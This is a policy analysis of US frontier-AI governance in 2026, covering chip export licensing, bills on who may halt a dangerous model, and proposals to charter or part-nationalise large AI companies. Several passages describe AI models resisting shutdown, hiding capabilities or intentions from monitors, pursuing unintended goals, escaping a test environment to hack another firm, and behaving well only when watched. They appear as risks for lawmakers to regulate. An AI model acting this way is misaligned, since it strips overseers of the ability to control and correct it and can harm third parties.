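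Congress has no role under the accord. The signers wrote that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology develops. But David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, said the arrangement did not require new legislation. Trump argued that the Justice Department and the FBI already provided regulation "automatically". They can prosecute a company that commits a crime, but carelessly training a dangerous model is not necessarily a crime.

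Warren called self-regulation "a recipe for disaster". House Speaker Mike Johnson, a Louisiana Republican, saw the alarm about AI as the real problem and called it "a Chinese psy-op", according to CBN's *Tech Leaders Agree to 'Self-Police' AI*. The accord could still help a legislator who wants a law. Six competitors have publicly accepted outside audits and called them critical to a safe future, so they will find it awkward to tell Congress that audits are impractical.

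On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials who are to coordinate federal AI policy. It has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, so the report is due around 1 February 2027, a few weeks after the new Congress meets. Crowell & Moring's list of those the force will work with includes AI companies, infrastructure operators, consumers, public interest groups and religious organizations, but not Congress. Trump created the force himself, so he or a later president can change its task or shut it down.

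### Licenses for chips

Developers need huge numbers of advanced chips to train a frontier model, so control over chips gives a government some control over who can build one. American companies need a license from the Commerce Department to sell the more advanced ones to China. In December 2025, after months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, the administration agreed to let the company sell its H200 chip, which is one generation behind its Blackwell chips, to approved Chinese customers. The government would get 25 percent of the revenue, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia's scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*.

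Congress did not vote on any of this. The scale of the approvals became public only on 19 November 2026, when Brian Mast, the Florida Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, released the licensing records. They showed that by 11 May the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, including 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba. The Pentagon now lists both as Chinese military companies, as Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*.

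None of those approved chips had shipped by May, and Nvidia has since said it stopped sending H200s to China. The records show what officials were willing to allow, but not that China's developers got the chips.

Commerce has also tightened the rules without waiting for Congress. Chinese developers had been renting computing power from data centers in other countries, which let them use chips they could not buy. In November the department began requiring a license to ship advanced chips to any data center worldwide that supplies large amounts of computing power to Chinese-headquartered companies. Because the requirement applies to shipments of physical chips, Commerce did not have to repeat its June claim that remote use is itself an export.

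The same rule formally ended the Biden administration's export controls on model weights, which Trump's officials had never enforced, as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains. Commerce removed the only published export control written for models five months after it had stopped two models. It may well send another private letter if it wants to stop a third.

The president's influence over Nvidia goes beyond licenses. Huang resigned on 12 November, and the board reinstated him 11 days later after Trump and Vance pressed the directors to bring him back. Five Democratic senators said Americans "deserve to know why the president intervened in this extraordinary manner". Meeks has pointed to Nvidia's reported $25 million gift towards the White House ballroom, which he says came months before the H200 approval. Companies have more reason to seek a president's favor when his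 officials decide sales case by case, though the timing does not prove that Nvidia received the approval in exchange for the gift.

### The chip bills

Congress tried to limit this discretion in 2025. The GAIN AI Act would have given American customers priority in buying advanced chips, but Nvidia lobbied against it with White House support, and negotiators dropped it from that year's defense bill.

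The new attempt has got further. On 3 December 2026 Tim Scott, the South Carolina Republican who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to put three chip bills into the final 2027 National Defense Authorization Act. Unnamed people told Eastland, for *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*, that he was the last lawmaker whose consent the negotiators needed. The table follows her account of the bills, whose final text was not yet public on 4 December.

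| Bill | What it would do | What officials would still decide |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern, and restrict Chinese firms' remote use of advanced chips | Licenses for older chips such as the H200 |
| Chip Security Act | Make Commerce require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad | Probably much of the technical detail |
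| MATCH Act | Tighten controls on chip-making equipment for China, after talks with allies | Whether companies such as the Dutch firm ASML may service restricted machines |

Trump has repeatedly said that he opposes selling Blackwell chips to China, so the ban would mainly stop him from changing his mind. It would not reverse the H200 decision. Lau and colleagues described a revised version that would be permanent, while Eastland reports a ban of at least 18 months. If Trump signed the bill in December, an 18-month ban would end in June 2028, while he was still president.

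The AI OVERWATCH Act would also treat advanced chip sales more like arms sales, so that Congress could block individual licenses, according to the Business Times. It is unclear how much of that remains in the final text. The power may also be limited, because after *Chadha* the president could veto the block, a problem that a ban written into law avoids. In 2019, for example, Congress voted to stop arms sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, but Trump vetoed the resolutions and the Senate could not override him.

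Both chambers must still pass the defense bill, but Congress has passed one every year for half a century. Republican leaders also have a reason to settle now, before Democrats control the negotiations in January.

Huang testified before Scott's committee within hours of Scott giving his approval. Scott told him that he could join "the cleanup crew or the cover-up crew" (KIOS, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee*, 2026). Warren said the main questions were how Huang had put national security at risk for profit and "why our government let him do that" (Hendrix, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, 2026). Huang disputes that Nvidia broke the law. He could answer only for the company, and Warren's question about the government was one for Lutnick. Democrats have promised to investigate both.

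### Should the executive have this much discretion?

The administration's best argument is that it can act faster than Congress. If someone finds a way to make a public model write working attacks on unknown security flaws, the government may have only hours to act, too little time for Congress to pass a bill. Officials also say that heavy regulation would help China catch up, and Kessler told the House committee he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security". They can add that Congress deliberately wrote export law broadly so that officials could respond to new technology.

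The need to act quickly is a good reason to allow a short emergency order, but it does not explain why Lutnick gave Anthropic no reasons or why senators were still waiting for a formal briefing days later. Congress could let Commerce act the same evening but require written reasons within a few days, notice to the relevant committees and an expiry date.

The June order weakens the argument from existing law, because in that order Commerce read a broad export law to cover a chatbot's answers. A new AI law with equally loose wording would not restrain a president much either.

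Companies also cannot plan around unpublished rules. The libertarian Cato Institute warns that AI developers will have to keep watching for the next "creative" use of the law. Some people suspected that the government had singled out Anthropic because of its fight with the Pentagon. The request to OpenAI is some evidence against that, although it did not come with the threat of prosecution that Anthropic received. A public standard for all developers would make it much easier to tell whether officials were treating one of them unfairly.

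Policies made this way also don't last. Trump revoked Biden's main AI order in his first week back in office, and the next president could drop the accord just as quickly. For this reason, Asterisk's *AI policy must fail gracefully* argues for writing protections into statutes and spreading authority beyond the executive, while accepting that this can also slow down a president with good policies. The chip ban has a similar drawback. Huang argues that keeping Nvidia out of China gives its Chinese rival Huawei a protected home market in which to improve its chips. If he is right, officials could quickly reverse a licensing policy, but a statutory ban would stay until it expired or Congress passed another bill.

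## Who would be allowed to stop a dangerous model under the bills before Congress?

In June 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used a general export law to make Anthropic withdraw two models. Congress has never decided who may stop a dangerous model, on what evidence or for how long. Members have since proposed very different answers. The FRONTIER Act would give the power to the Secretary of Commerce, and the AI Kill Switch Act would give it to the Secretary of Homeland Security. Under a draft that Anthropic wrote, a judge would have to agree before a model could be stopped.

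People who disagree about the June order can still agree that Congress should write such a law. A commentary from the Institute for Law and AI (LawAI) takes no position on whether the order was wise, but objects that officials had to improvise with legally doubtful powers and gave Anthropic no due process.

### The Secretary of Commerce

The FRONTIER Act grew out of a draft called the Great American AI Act, which relied heavily on audits by federally licensed outside organizations. AI safety groups liked the draft, but NetChoice, a tech industry group, objected that the audits could expose trade secrets, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Over seven weeks of feedback, the sponsors reworked the parts about the Commerce Department, according to a release on Capitol Releases.

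Under the U.S. House of Representatives text that resulted, stopping a model would work like this:

1. The Secretary of Commerce makes a preliminary determination that a model presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The Secretary must consult the new Under Secretary for AI Security but can overrule that official.
2. The company gets notice and a chance to fix the problem. If the danger is too urgent for that, the Secretary can skip this step but must explain why in writing.
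3. A provisional order takes effect as soon as the company receives it. It can cover the whole model, or only certain users or uses. It also covers modified versions of the model and later models trained largely on its outputs, so the company cannot escape by retraining and renaming it.
4. The company has ten days to ask for a hearing. The Secretary then has 30 days to hold it and decide, and must show that adequate evidence supports the order. The Secretary may choose the hearing officer.
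5. The Secretary issues a final order with written reasons, or lets the provisional one lapse after 45 days at most. A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it any number of times by making a new finding each time.
6. The company can now go to the federal district court in Washington, D.C. The judge can overturn the order if it is arbitrary or unlawful.

A company that asked for a hearing could wait a month or more before a judge looked at the evidence. The June controls on Anthropic lasted 18 days. An order that short would end before any court could review it, and no court could ever review it if the Secretary never issued a final order.

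The bill makes an exception for claims that the law itself, or the Secretary's authority under it, is unconstitutional. It is unclear whether the exception would help a company that thinks the Secretary is punishing it for its opinions. Anthropic successfully made roughly that argument against the Pentagon in San Francisco.

"Imminent catastrophic risk" is also a looser standard than it sounds. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in one incident, and an imminent one as "present or impending." Under a literal reading, the risk has to exist now, but the harm could be months away. A judge might read it more narrowly, since Congress presumably meant "imminent" to restrict the power.

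The clause that stops other federal officials, including the president, from restricting a frontier model on the same grounds partly addresses Trahan's complaint about the June directive. But an official could avoid the clause by giving a different reason. The jailbreak that apparently prompted Lutnick's letter may have threatened far less than $1 billion in damage. A future secretary could cite a smaller danger, such as China copying the model, and use export law again. The company could sue, but would have to persuade a judge that catastrophic risk was a substantial part of the real reason.

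A president could misuse this power to punish an unfriendly company, which is the misuse people usually fear, or to protect a friendly one by having the Secretary do nothing. If a licensed auditor decided that a model from one of the largest developers posed an imminent catastrophic risk, the auditor would have to tell the Secretary within 72 hours, but the Secretary would only have to consider issuing an order. Congressional committees would get a copy of every order within three days, but nobody would have to tell them about a warning that the Secretary ignored.

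State attorneys general who sign up to receive the auditors' reports and referrals might pass the warnings on to the committees. A short amendment could require the warnings to be sent to the committees directly.

The auditors depend on the same department, because the Under Secretary, whom the Secretary appoints, grants their licenses and can revoke them. The bill lists the grounds for revoking a license, which makes it harder to remove an auditor just for reporting unfavorable findings. But some of those grounds involve judgment, such as whether new technology has made an auditor's methods obsolete.

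### The Secretary of Homeland Security

Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran's bill would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a company to use its kill switch. The Secretary would first have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, but neither could veto the order. The response would have to be proportionate, and could be as small as suspending one user's account. A company that defied an order could be fined up to $20 million a day.

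According to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), the Secretary could act against a system that "can cause catastrophic harm". The power in the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) is both narrower and broader than that. It is narrower because the Secretary must find that an incident has already happened. It is broader because the incident need not be catastrophic. Four kinds count:

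- interference with a lawful instruction to shut the system down;
- unintended behavior by the system that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage;
- the system hiding a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- the system pursuing a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

The Kill Switch Act would let the Secretary of Homeland Security respond to a disobedient system before it caused any harm, but it does less about an obedient one used by dangerous people. Suppose a model gives a terrorist new and detailed help in making a pathogen. The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce stop the model before anyone used the pathogen. Under the Kill Switch Act, the Secretary of Homeland Security would probably have to wait for an attack, unless a court accepted that helping the terrorist was itself an unintended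 goal.

The third kind of incident is unusually relevant to the concern about concentrated power. A model that hid a secret loyalty from its monitors would be concealing an intention, so the Secretary could order it shut down. The FRONTIER Act would also require a risk of mass death or enormous damage. But if the model were secretly loyal to the president, the president could fire the Secretary responsible for deciding whether to shut it down.

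A company could get to court faster under this bill. It would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and if the Secretary didn't respond within five days, the request would count as denied. It could also petition the Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit within 60 days of the order. But the order would have no end date, so a company that lost in court might have to wait for the Secretary to lift it. The Secretary would have to report each order to Congress, but the bill sets no deadline.

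Lieu and Moran would also let the department decide whom the law covers. The initial definitions cover companies that earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous year and systems that cost more than $100 million in computing power to develop. The Secretary would update both definitions by regulation every year. That would help the law keep up as training gets cheaper, but a politically minded Secretary could exempt a favored company. The bill lists factors the Secretary must consider, such as the burden on small businesses, and a court could use them to review the changes.

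None of these powers works well on a model whose weights anyone can download. *AI kill switch bill needs to be passed this year* gives Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, as one example. An American official could order a company to stop offering such a model, but people who had downloaded it would still have their copies.

### Bills that leave the decision to Congress

Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal's Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would create a testing program at the Energy Department. The department would have to start standardized tests within 90 days of enactment, including tests for loss of control, foreign weaponization and "scheming behavior", according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Some of the tests would be classified.

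A developer that refused to cooperate with the program could not deploy its model. But the Secretary of Energy could not halt a model for doing badly in the tests. The Secretary would send findings and options to Congress, which would have to pass another law to act on them. Congress would also have to approve any change to which systems the bill covers.

This prevents the department from quietly expanding its own power. But Congress would have to vote again whenever new technology made the definition outdated, and the president would normally have to sign the change.

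In September, Hawley and Blumenthal asked congressional leaders for a vote and wrote that "Industry-led evaluations are not enough" (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). Their bill would provide independent evaluations but would not specify what to do about a bad result.

Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar's bill would have Congress itself ban superintelligence and pause other advanced AI development until a new cabinet-level agency, created by the bill, had rules and a process for reviewing models. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders's office, announced penalties of up to 20 years in prison for people and a "corporate death penalty" for companies, which usually means dissolving them.

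This bill would make developers wait until the agency lets them start again, whereas the other bills let them carry on until somebody stops them. A president could no longer help friends by doing nothing, but could keep the whole industry waiting by leaving the agency without a head, or end the pause quickly by having the agency adopt weak rules. Once the agency reviewed individual models, it would have something close to a licensing power, which a president could use to approve one company's model and delay another's.

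Sanders says that the people must determine the future and that it cannot be left to "a handful of Big Tech oligarchs." The bill provides for an expert advisory board, although the agency could presumably ignore its advice. Only the permanent ban would leave the executive no choice, though someone would still have to decide whether a given system is superintelligent.

### Anthropic's draft

In October, Politico reported that Anthropic had been showing members of Congress its draft bill. Under the draft, the Commerce Department could ask a federal judge in Washington, D.C., to suspend a model, but could not suspend one itself, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. No other federal department or official could suspend one either. The judge would have to find a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious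 injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack, or a model escaping its developer's control.

Independent evaluators would assess the companies and report any imminent risk to the department within 72 hours. The companies could pay the evaluators, as long as the payment did not depend on the result. The FRONTIER Act has a similar arrangement.

AI safety advocates were angry about Anthropic's leaked draft bill because they thought it would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and Anthropic said it would revise the bill (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" and more than other leading AI companies had done, but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

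After the June order, Anthropic would benefit from a law that put a judge between it and the Commerce Department, but the draft would also impose testing, publication and reporting duties on the company. An Anthropic spokesperson said the draft would give the government the "ability to block or deter dangerous deployments of the most powerful models".

Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) notes that Anthropic's draft borrows language from California's AI laws, and the FRONTIER Act uses the same figures of 50 people and $1 billion. The court requirement is the most distinctive part of the draft and the one that would have helped Anthropic most in June. That is a reason to examine it carefully, though it may still be a good idea.

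| Proposal | Who decides | Trigger | Who reviews the decision | How long it lasts | What Congress keeps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FRONTIER Act | Secretary of Commerce | Imminent catastrophic risk | The Secretary, then the federal district court in D.C. | Up to 45 days, then 90 days at a time | A copy of each order within three days and a report twice a year |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Secretary of Homeland Security | An incident outside testing, such as resisting shutdown | The Secretary, and the D.C. Circuit | No set limit | A report on each order |
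| Hawley and Blumenthal's bill | Nobody can halt a model over its test results | Refusing to cooperate with testing bars deployment | No halt order to review | Until the developer cooperates | The definition of a covered system, and the choice of what to do after the tests |
| Sanders and Casar's bill | Congress; a new agency then ends the pause | Superintelligence, or any advanced development during the pause | Not in the announcement | The ban is permanent; the pause lasts until the agency has rules | The ban, which only another law could lift |
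| Anthropic's draft | A federal judge in D.C., if the Commerce Department asks | Imminent risk of mass casualties or over $1 billion in damage | Presumably a higher court | Not reported | Not reported |

### Proposals without a bill text

*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes the Senate's main effort, which had no public text as of September. Under the proposal, the government could block the release of some models, and companies could challenge that decision in federal court. The majority leader, John Thune, was negotiating the bill with Ted Cruz and the Minnesota Democrat Amy Klobuchar. They also wanted a duty of care, which would require developers to design their models with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks.

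The negotiators had not settled how much power the government would have or who would run the safety tests. The tests matter because whoever runs them produces the evidence for blocking a model. Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts to test and verify their models.

Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published a framework in October. Under it, the National Institute of Standards and Technology would write safety standards, and independent auditors would check that developers met them before releasing a model, according to MeriTalk. Cantwell lists AI agents that escape secure test environments among the risks, but she describes no procedure for ordering a developer to stop. She is in line to chair the committee in January, so her view may soon count for more than the negotiators' September terms.

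House Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy released an outline of a SAFE AI Act on 19 November. Jacobs promised a "targeted emergency authority" over models that pose a serious and immediate danger. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) also promises due process but does not specify who would use the authority or which court would review it. Beyer said the three were still asking experts for advice on the text.

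### An escape during a test

Suppose a large developer is testing how well a new model can hack. The model gets out of its test environment, breaks into another company's servers and copies some files. Nobody is hurt, and cleaning up costs a few million dollars. The developer has stopped the test but wants to resume it next week with better software around the model. Something similar happened to Hugging Face in July.

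Under the FRONTIER Act, the developer would have to report any loss of control within 72 hours. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reads this as covering every escape from a test environment. The post welcomes the pressure on developers but points out that they could report fewer escapes either because they trained their models not to try or because they ended up with models that try only when nobody is watching.

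The Secretary of Commerce could then probably stop the test without anyone else's agreement. The break-in caused far less than $1 billion in damage, but the Secretary would only need to find a material risk that the model could cause that much next time. An autonomous cyberattack and an escape from the developer's control both count as possible sources of that risk. The Secretary could therefore make a plausible case for stopping the test, and no judge would review the evidence before a final order. If the Secretary chose not to act, the developer could resume the test.

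The Kill Switch Act is harder to apply. The model pursued a goal that its developer did not intend, which would normally be enough for the Act to apply, but the bill excludes anything that happens in "red-teaming or other structured testing". In red-teaming, testers attack a system to find its flaws. The bill defines it as taking place in a controlled environment, which the model had left. The bill does not define other structured testing. The developer would argue that the whole episode was part of a test, and the Secretary would reply that nobody had agreed to test the other company's servers.

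I think the Secretary has the better argument, but a court might disagree, and then nobody could stop the model under this bill. The developer could also argue that the bill does not apply to a model it has not yet offered to customers, because the bill covers companies that make "such technology" available to others and earn money from it. The text is dated 13 July, ten days before Lieu and Moran introduced it, and Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed its role in the hack only days before the introduction. The sponsors may therefore have written the exclusion without a case like this in mind, and could fix it fairly easily.

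Under Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department would have to convince a judge that resuming the test created an imminent risk of catastrophe. It might well lose, because the escape had harmed nobody and the developer had improved its safeguards. Meanwhile, no other agency could suspend the model.

Under Hawley and Blumenthal's bill, the Secretary of Energy could demand the model's weights and test it, but nobody could order the developer to stop. The bill's ban on deployment would not help, because the developer is not trying to deploy the model yet. The Senate negotiators' proposed power to block releases and Cantwell's audits before release would have the same weakness if they went no further.

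### Are the thresholds too high?

The LessWrong post objects that the FRONTIER Act's strongest powers apply only to catastrophic risk. Baker Botts observes that none of the incidents AI companies recently disclosed caused $1 billion in damage or widespread deaths. If officials wait for harm on that scale, they will use these powers too late.

Neither the FRONTIER Act nor Anthropic's draft requires harm to have happened before an official can stop a model. A model that gives clear instructions for making a dangerous virus poses a catastrophic risk before anyone follows them. A high threshold for stopping a model protects companies from a president looking for excuses. If any escape by a model were enough, an official could probably find a reason to shut down almost every leading developer in turn.

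But high thresholds may hold back honest officials more than dishonest ones, because it is very hard to estimate the chance that a small escape will lead to a huge one. A cautious Secretary might do nothing without strong evidence, while a vindictive one could make a weak case and expect the court to defer.

Congress could set different thresholds for different orders. If a model had just broken into another company during a test, its developer could be required to stop the test for a week. A longer suspension, or one that affected customers, would require a catastrophic risk. Lieu and Moran's bill moves toward this by requiring proportionate responses, but it leaves the choice to the Secretary.

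### Would a judge be too slow?

The main argument for requiring a judge's approval is that a judge would have demanded more of an explanation than Lutnick gave in June. Judges also have life tenure, so a president cannot fire them for protecting an unpopular company.

The argument against requiring a court's approval first is that the court may act too slowly and know too little to decide well. A model that can copy itself across the internet might do so in an hour, and the developer could keep using the model while the lawyers argued. Judges are not AI experts, the developer will usually know more about its model than the government does, and the evidence may be classified.

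Courts can act faster than their reputation suggests. Anthropic won its injunction against the Pentagon less than four weeks after the formal notices, which is quick for a contested case. In an emergency, a federal judge can issue a temporary restraining order the same day, sometimes without hearing the other side. Published accounts of Anthropic's draft do not mention a deadline for the judge. A short one would answer part of the objection that courts are too slow, though no court could rule within an hour.

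An official who wrongly stops a model for three days loses the company money and annoys its customers, whereas people may die if a judge takes three days to stop a model that is attacking hospitals. That is a reason to let somebody act immediately, but it does not justify an order that lasts 45 days before a court can examine the evidence.

*Governing AI R&D (2025)*, a legal framework for restricting dangerous AI, argues that an agency in this field has to be fast, but also that requiring approval for AI models may raise questions of procedural due process (the right to notice and a fair hearing). The FRONTIER Act is designed to satisfy both concerns by letting the Secretary act first and giving the company a hearing afterwards. But the Secretary runs the hearing and decides whether the order was right, so the hearing is a weak check on a Secretary who acted for political reasons.

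Surveillance law has a better rule. In an emergency, the attorney general can authorize intelligence surveillance without a court order but must apply for one within seven days. A similar rule for AI would let the Secretary of Commerce stop a model immediately, but the order would expire after a week unless a judge extended it. This would be slower than the FRONTIER Act only for orders the Secretary could not justify within a week.

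Requiring a judge's approval to suspend a model would do little if the Secretary of Commerce refused to seek a suspension. Under Anthropic's draft, only the Commerce Department could ask for one, so a president could protect a favored company by telling the department not to ask. Congress could also let others ask, such as a state attorney general or the independent evaluator who found the danger, but a judge would still have to approve the suspension.

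## How have legislators proposed to limit the power of large AI companies?

Some members of Congress want to reduce the power of large AI companies directly. A law that only lets an official stop a dangerous model doesn't make the company that built it any smaller. Pramila Jayapal, a Democrat from Washington State, would require every AI company to hold a public charter and would break up the largest ones. Bernie Sanders would give the public half their stock. Other proposals would pay for computers that researchers could share, or strengthen competition law.

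### How concentrated is the industry?

Some parts of the AI industry are much more concentrated than others. Asad Ramzanali, who directs AI policy at a Vanderbilt University policy center, described four layers to a House subcommittee (*Testimony of Asad Ramzanali*, 2025): chips, the cloud data centers that use them, the models trained there, and the applications people use. By his figures, Amazon, Microsoft and Google had two-thirds of the cloud market by revenue in mid-2025. Each also designs chips, develops models and controls important applications.

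Cloud companies that sell their own AI models compete with their customers. A start-up may rent computers from a cloud company that has invested in it and sells a rival model. Ramzanali cited documented cases of cloud companies prioritizing large firms they had invested in over smaller start-ups when allocating computing power.

The market for AI models seems less concentrated. Within about two months of falling out with Anthropic, the Pentagon reportedly had agreements with eight other suppliers. A developer has limited power over a customer with that many possible replacements. But the eight suppliers are less independent of one another than they appear if they rent computing power from the same few cloud companies.

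Investors, at least, expect these companies to become extremely powerful. AP's *Bernie Sanders unveils plan to give the public direct ownership of AI* (2026) put Anthropic's recent valuation at $965 billion. Sanders estimates that half the stock of the largest AI companies is worth about $7 trillion, so all of it would be worth about $14 trillion. Valuations don't measure market share, and they could fall a long way if the profits don't arrive. A legislator would learn more from each developer's share of the world's AI computing power, but companies have little reason to publish that.

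### A charter to operate

Jayapal released her National AI Charter Act on 1 October 2026 as a framework, without bill text yet. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026), companies worth less than $1 billion would apply for a charter from a new National AI Charter Authority, while those worth $1 billion or more would need approval from Congress. Every company would need reapproval after ten years.

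A chartered company's board would have to include a technical safety specialist, a union representative and a public-interest advocate. Its executives would have to certify every quarter, under penalty of perjury, that the company was complying. The government would test high-risk systems in isolated facilities and approve them before release, and federal inspectors could order a shutdown directly. A company that broke the rules badly enough would lose its charter and have to close.

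Three directors on a board of twelve could not outvote the others, but they would see internal documents and could ask awkward questions before the company released a model. Those powers might matter more than their votes, particularly if the law let them tell the Authority what they learned.

The framework would also bar a chartered company from owning both AI infrastructure and AI systems. The company could not operate in search or social media, or own a retail, banking or pharmaceutical business. The framework would ban cross-equity stakes, shared directors and exclusive bundling deals, so Google would presumably have to give up its stake in Anthropic.

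These rules could break up Amazon, whose headquarters is in Jayapal's district. The company rents out computers, sells access to other developers' models, makes its own Nova models and runs a large retail business. The rule on infrastructure and systems would make it give up either its AI data centers or Nova. The ban on retail might then separate the retail business from whichever of the two it kept.

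The framework does not define "AI company" or explain how the restrictions apply to particular corporate structures, so its effects are uncertain. Under a broad definition, a bank that trains its own fraud detector could count as an AI company and would then violate the rule against AI companies owning banks. A large company would be able to continue much as before under a narrow definition by moving its models into a subsidiary.

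*Jayapal Introduces Legislative Framework Establishing National Charter System to Rein in AI* (Office of Rep. Pramila Jayapal, 2026) compares the charter to those of national banks. Common Dreams reported that Lina Khan, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission, endorsed the framework because banks, drug makers and nuclear operators already have to meet public terms before they do business. But none of them normally needs a vote of Congress to do so. For example, the Comptroller of the Currency, a Treasury official, charters national banks.

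Congress itself chartered the Second Bank of the United States, and in 1832 it voted to renew the charter. President Andrew Jackson, who regarded the bank as a political enemy, vetoed the renewal, and the charter expired four years later. Under *INS v. Chadha*, binding congressional approval of an AI company's charter would also require a bill that goes to the president. A president who disliked Anthropic could veto its charter, and 41 senators could block any company's.

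O'Keefe's proposal for government AI and Jayapal's plan both impose a ban unless Congress approves. Under O'Keefe's proposal, a deadlock means the FBI has to keep working without a new system, but under Jayapal's plan it could close a business that had done nothing wrong. Every large AI company would therefore have a strong reason to stay friendly with both parties' leaders. Congress could reduce this danger by voting only on the first approval and letting the Authority renew a charter when the company had met its conditions.

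In the Capitol Forum op-ed *AI Companies Should Need a Federal Charter to Operate* (2026), Jayapal argues that controlling entry to the market would end Big Tech's dominance and let responsible alternatives emerge. The separation rules might do that, because a cloud company with no model of its own has less reason to mistreat a developer. The entry requirement itself would make it harder for alternatives to emerge, because newcomers would have to meet it too.

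According to the op-ed, the bill would also ban models with catastrophic risks, which include any scenario in which AI could "facilitate crime." Almost any useful model could help with some crime, so if the final bill kept wording that broad, nobody could fully comply and the Authority would choose which companies to excuse. State attorneys general would advise the Authority and could enforce the federal rules themselves. This would help if the Authority were too lenient, but they could do less for a company it had unfairly refused.

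### A public half-share

Sen. Bernie Sanders wants the public to own part of the large AI companies. His June 2026 bill would impose a one-time 50 percent tax on the stock of AI companies with at least $200 million in annual AI sales. The companies would pay in shares, which would go into a public fund. According to the bill's text, published by his office, the tax would also apply to shares that a company issues later, including those it gives employees as pay. Otherwise, a company could shrink the public's portion by issuing more stock.

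An Independent Commission for Democratic AI would vote the shares. The summary of the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* provides for seven commissioners. The president would nominate them from a list supplied by Congress, and the Senate would confirm them. No more than four could belong to the same party. They would include a chair, a vice chair and one member each for labor, fund management, AI safety, privacy and public safety. Their mandate covers worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, the environment and financial solvency.

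Founders often keep control of a company through special shares with extra votes. Under the plan in the summary, companies would hand over equity in exact proportion to their outstanding shares, which appears to mean half of each kind of share. If so, the commission would get about half the votes, and Mark Zuckerberg would probably lose his voting majority in Meta's AI business.

Half the votes would not let the commission run a company. Shareholders normally vote on directors, mergers and changes to the company's basic rules, while directors and managers decide whether to release a model. The commission could block most things that need a majority of shareholders, but it would usually need support from at least one other investor to put its own people on the board. PYMNTS's *Bernie Sanders Prepping Bill To Give the Public 50% Stakes in AI*, an early account, described equal board representation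 for the government, but the later summary mentions only the shares. Without board seats, the commissioners might not learn about a dangerous model any sooner than other shareholders.

The bill would therefore transfer some control as well as money, a distinction Sanders stresses. He told AP that people like Trump and Sam Altman might be willing to "buy off the public" with 5 percent of profits. OpenAI has proposed a public wealth fund to give every citizen a stake in AI-driven growth, and Trump has talked about the public becoming a partner. A fund that held nonvoting shares would pay the public without changing who controls the companies.

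Sanders's bill would give seven officials chosen by the president control of half the votes at every large AI company. Congress's list of candidates and the limit on members from one party would make it harder to fill the commission with loyalists. But if a president could fire commissioners, as Trump has done at other independent agencies, he could end up directing their votes. That would bring the strongest developers much closer to being controlled by one person.

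The Trump administration's ideas have fewer safeguards of this kind. TAG24's *Bernie Sanders calls for 50% public stake in AI giants* describes a White House split between Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who wanted to put AI shares into investment accounts for children, and Howard Lutnick, who preferred a sovereign wealth fund. If such a fund had voting shares and no independent commission, the president's officials would have a shareholder's influence over AI companies in addition to the powers that Lutnick used against Anthropic in June.

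The payments would also affect how the public's representatives behaved. The fund would pay out 5 percent of its value each year, which Sanders estimates at $350 billion, or a little over $1,000 per American. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) reports that the fund could not sell its shares and that Sanders expects the money to come from dividends. Because the fund would own only half the stock, the companies would have to pay total dividends of about $700 billion. Sanders acknowledged that many AI companies don't currently make a profit.

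If the money did arrive, voters would come to rely on it, and a commissioner who wanted to delay a profitable model would be reducing everyone's payments. In *Bernie Sanders Has His Eye on AI*, Perticone saw a similar conflict between the fund and Sanders's proposed moratorium on new AI data centers, which would reduce the value of the fund's shares. Perticone assumes that the fund exists mainly to make money. Sanders could reply that he would accept smaller payments in exchange for the power to say no, though he has advertised both.

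Norway's sovereign wealth fund, which Sanders cites as a model, owns at most 10 percent of any public company. A smaller stake would make the government less dependent on AI profits but give it less say over AI companies.

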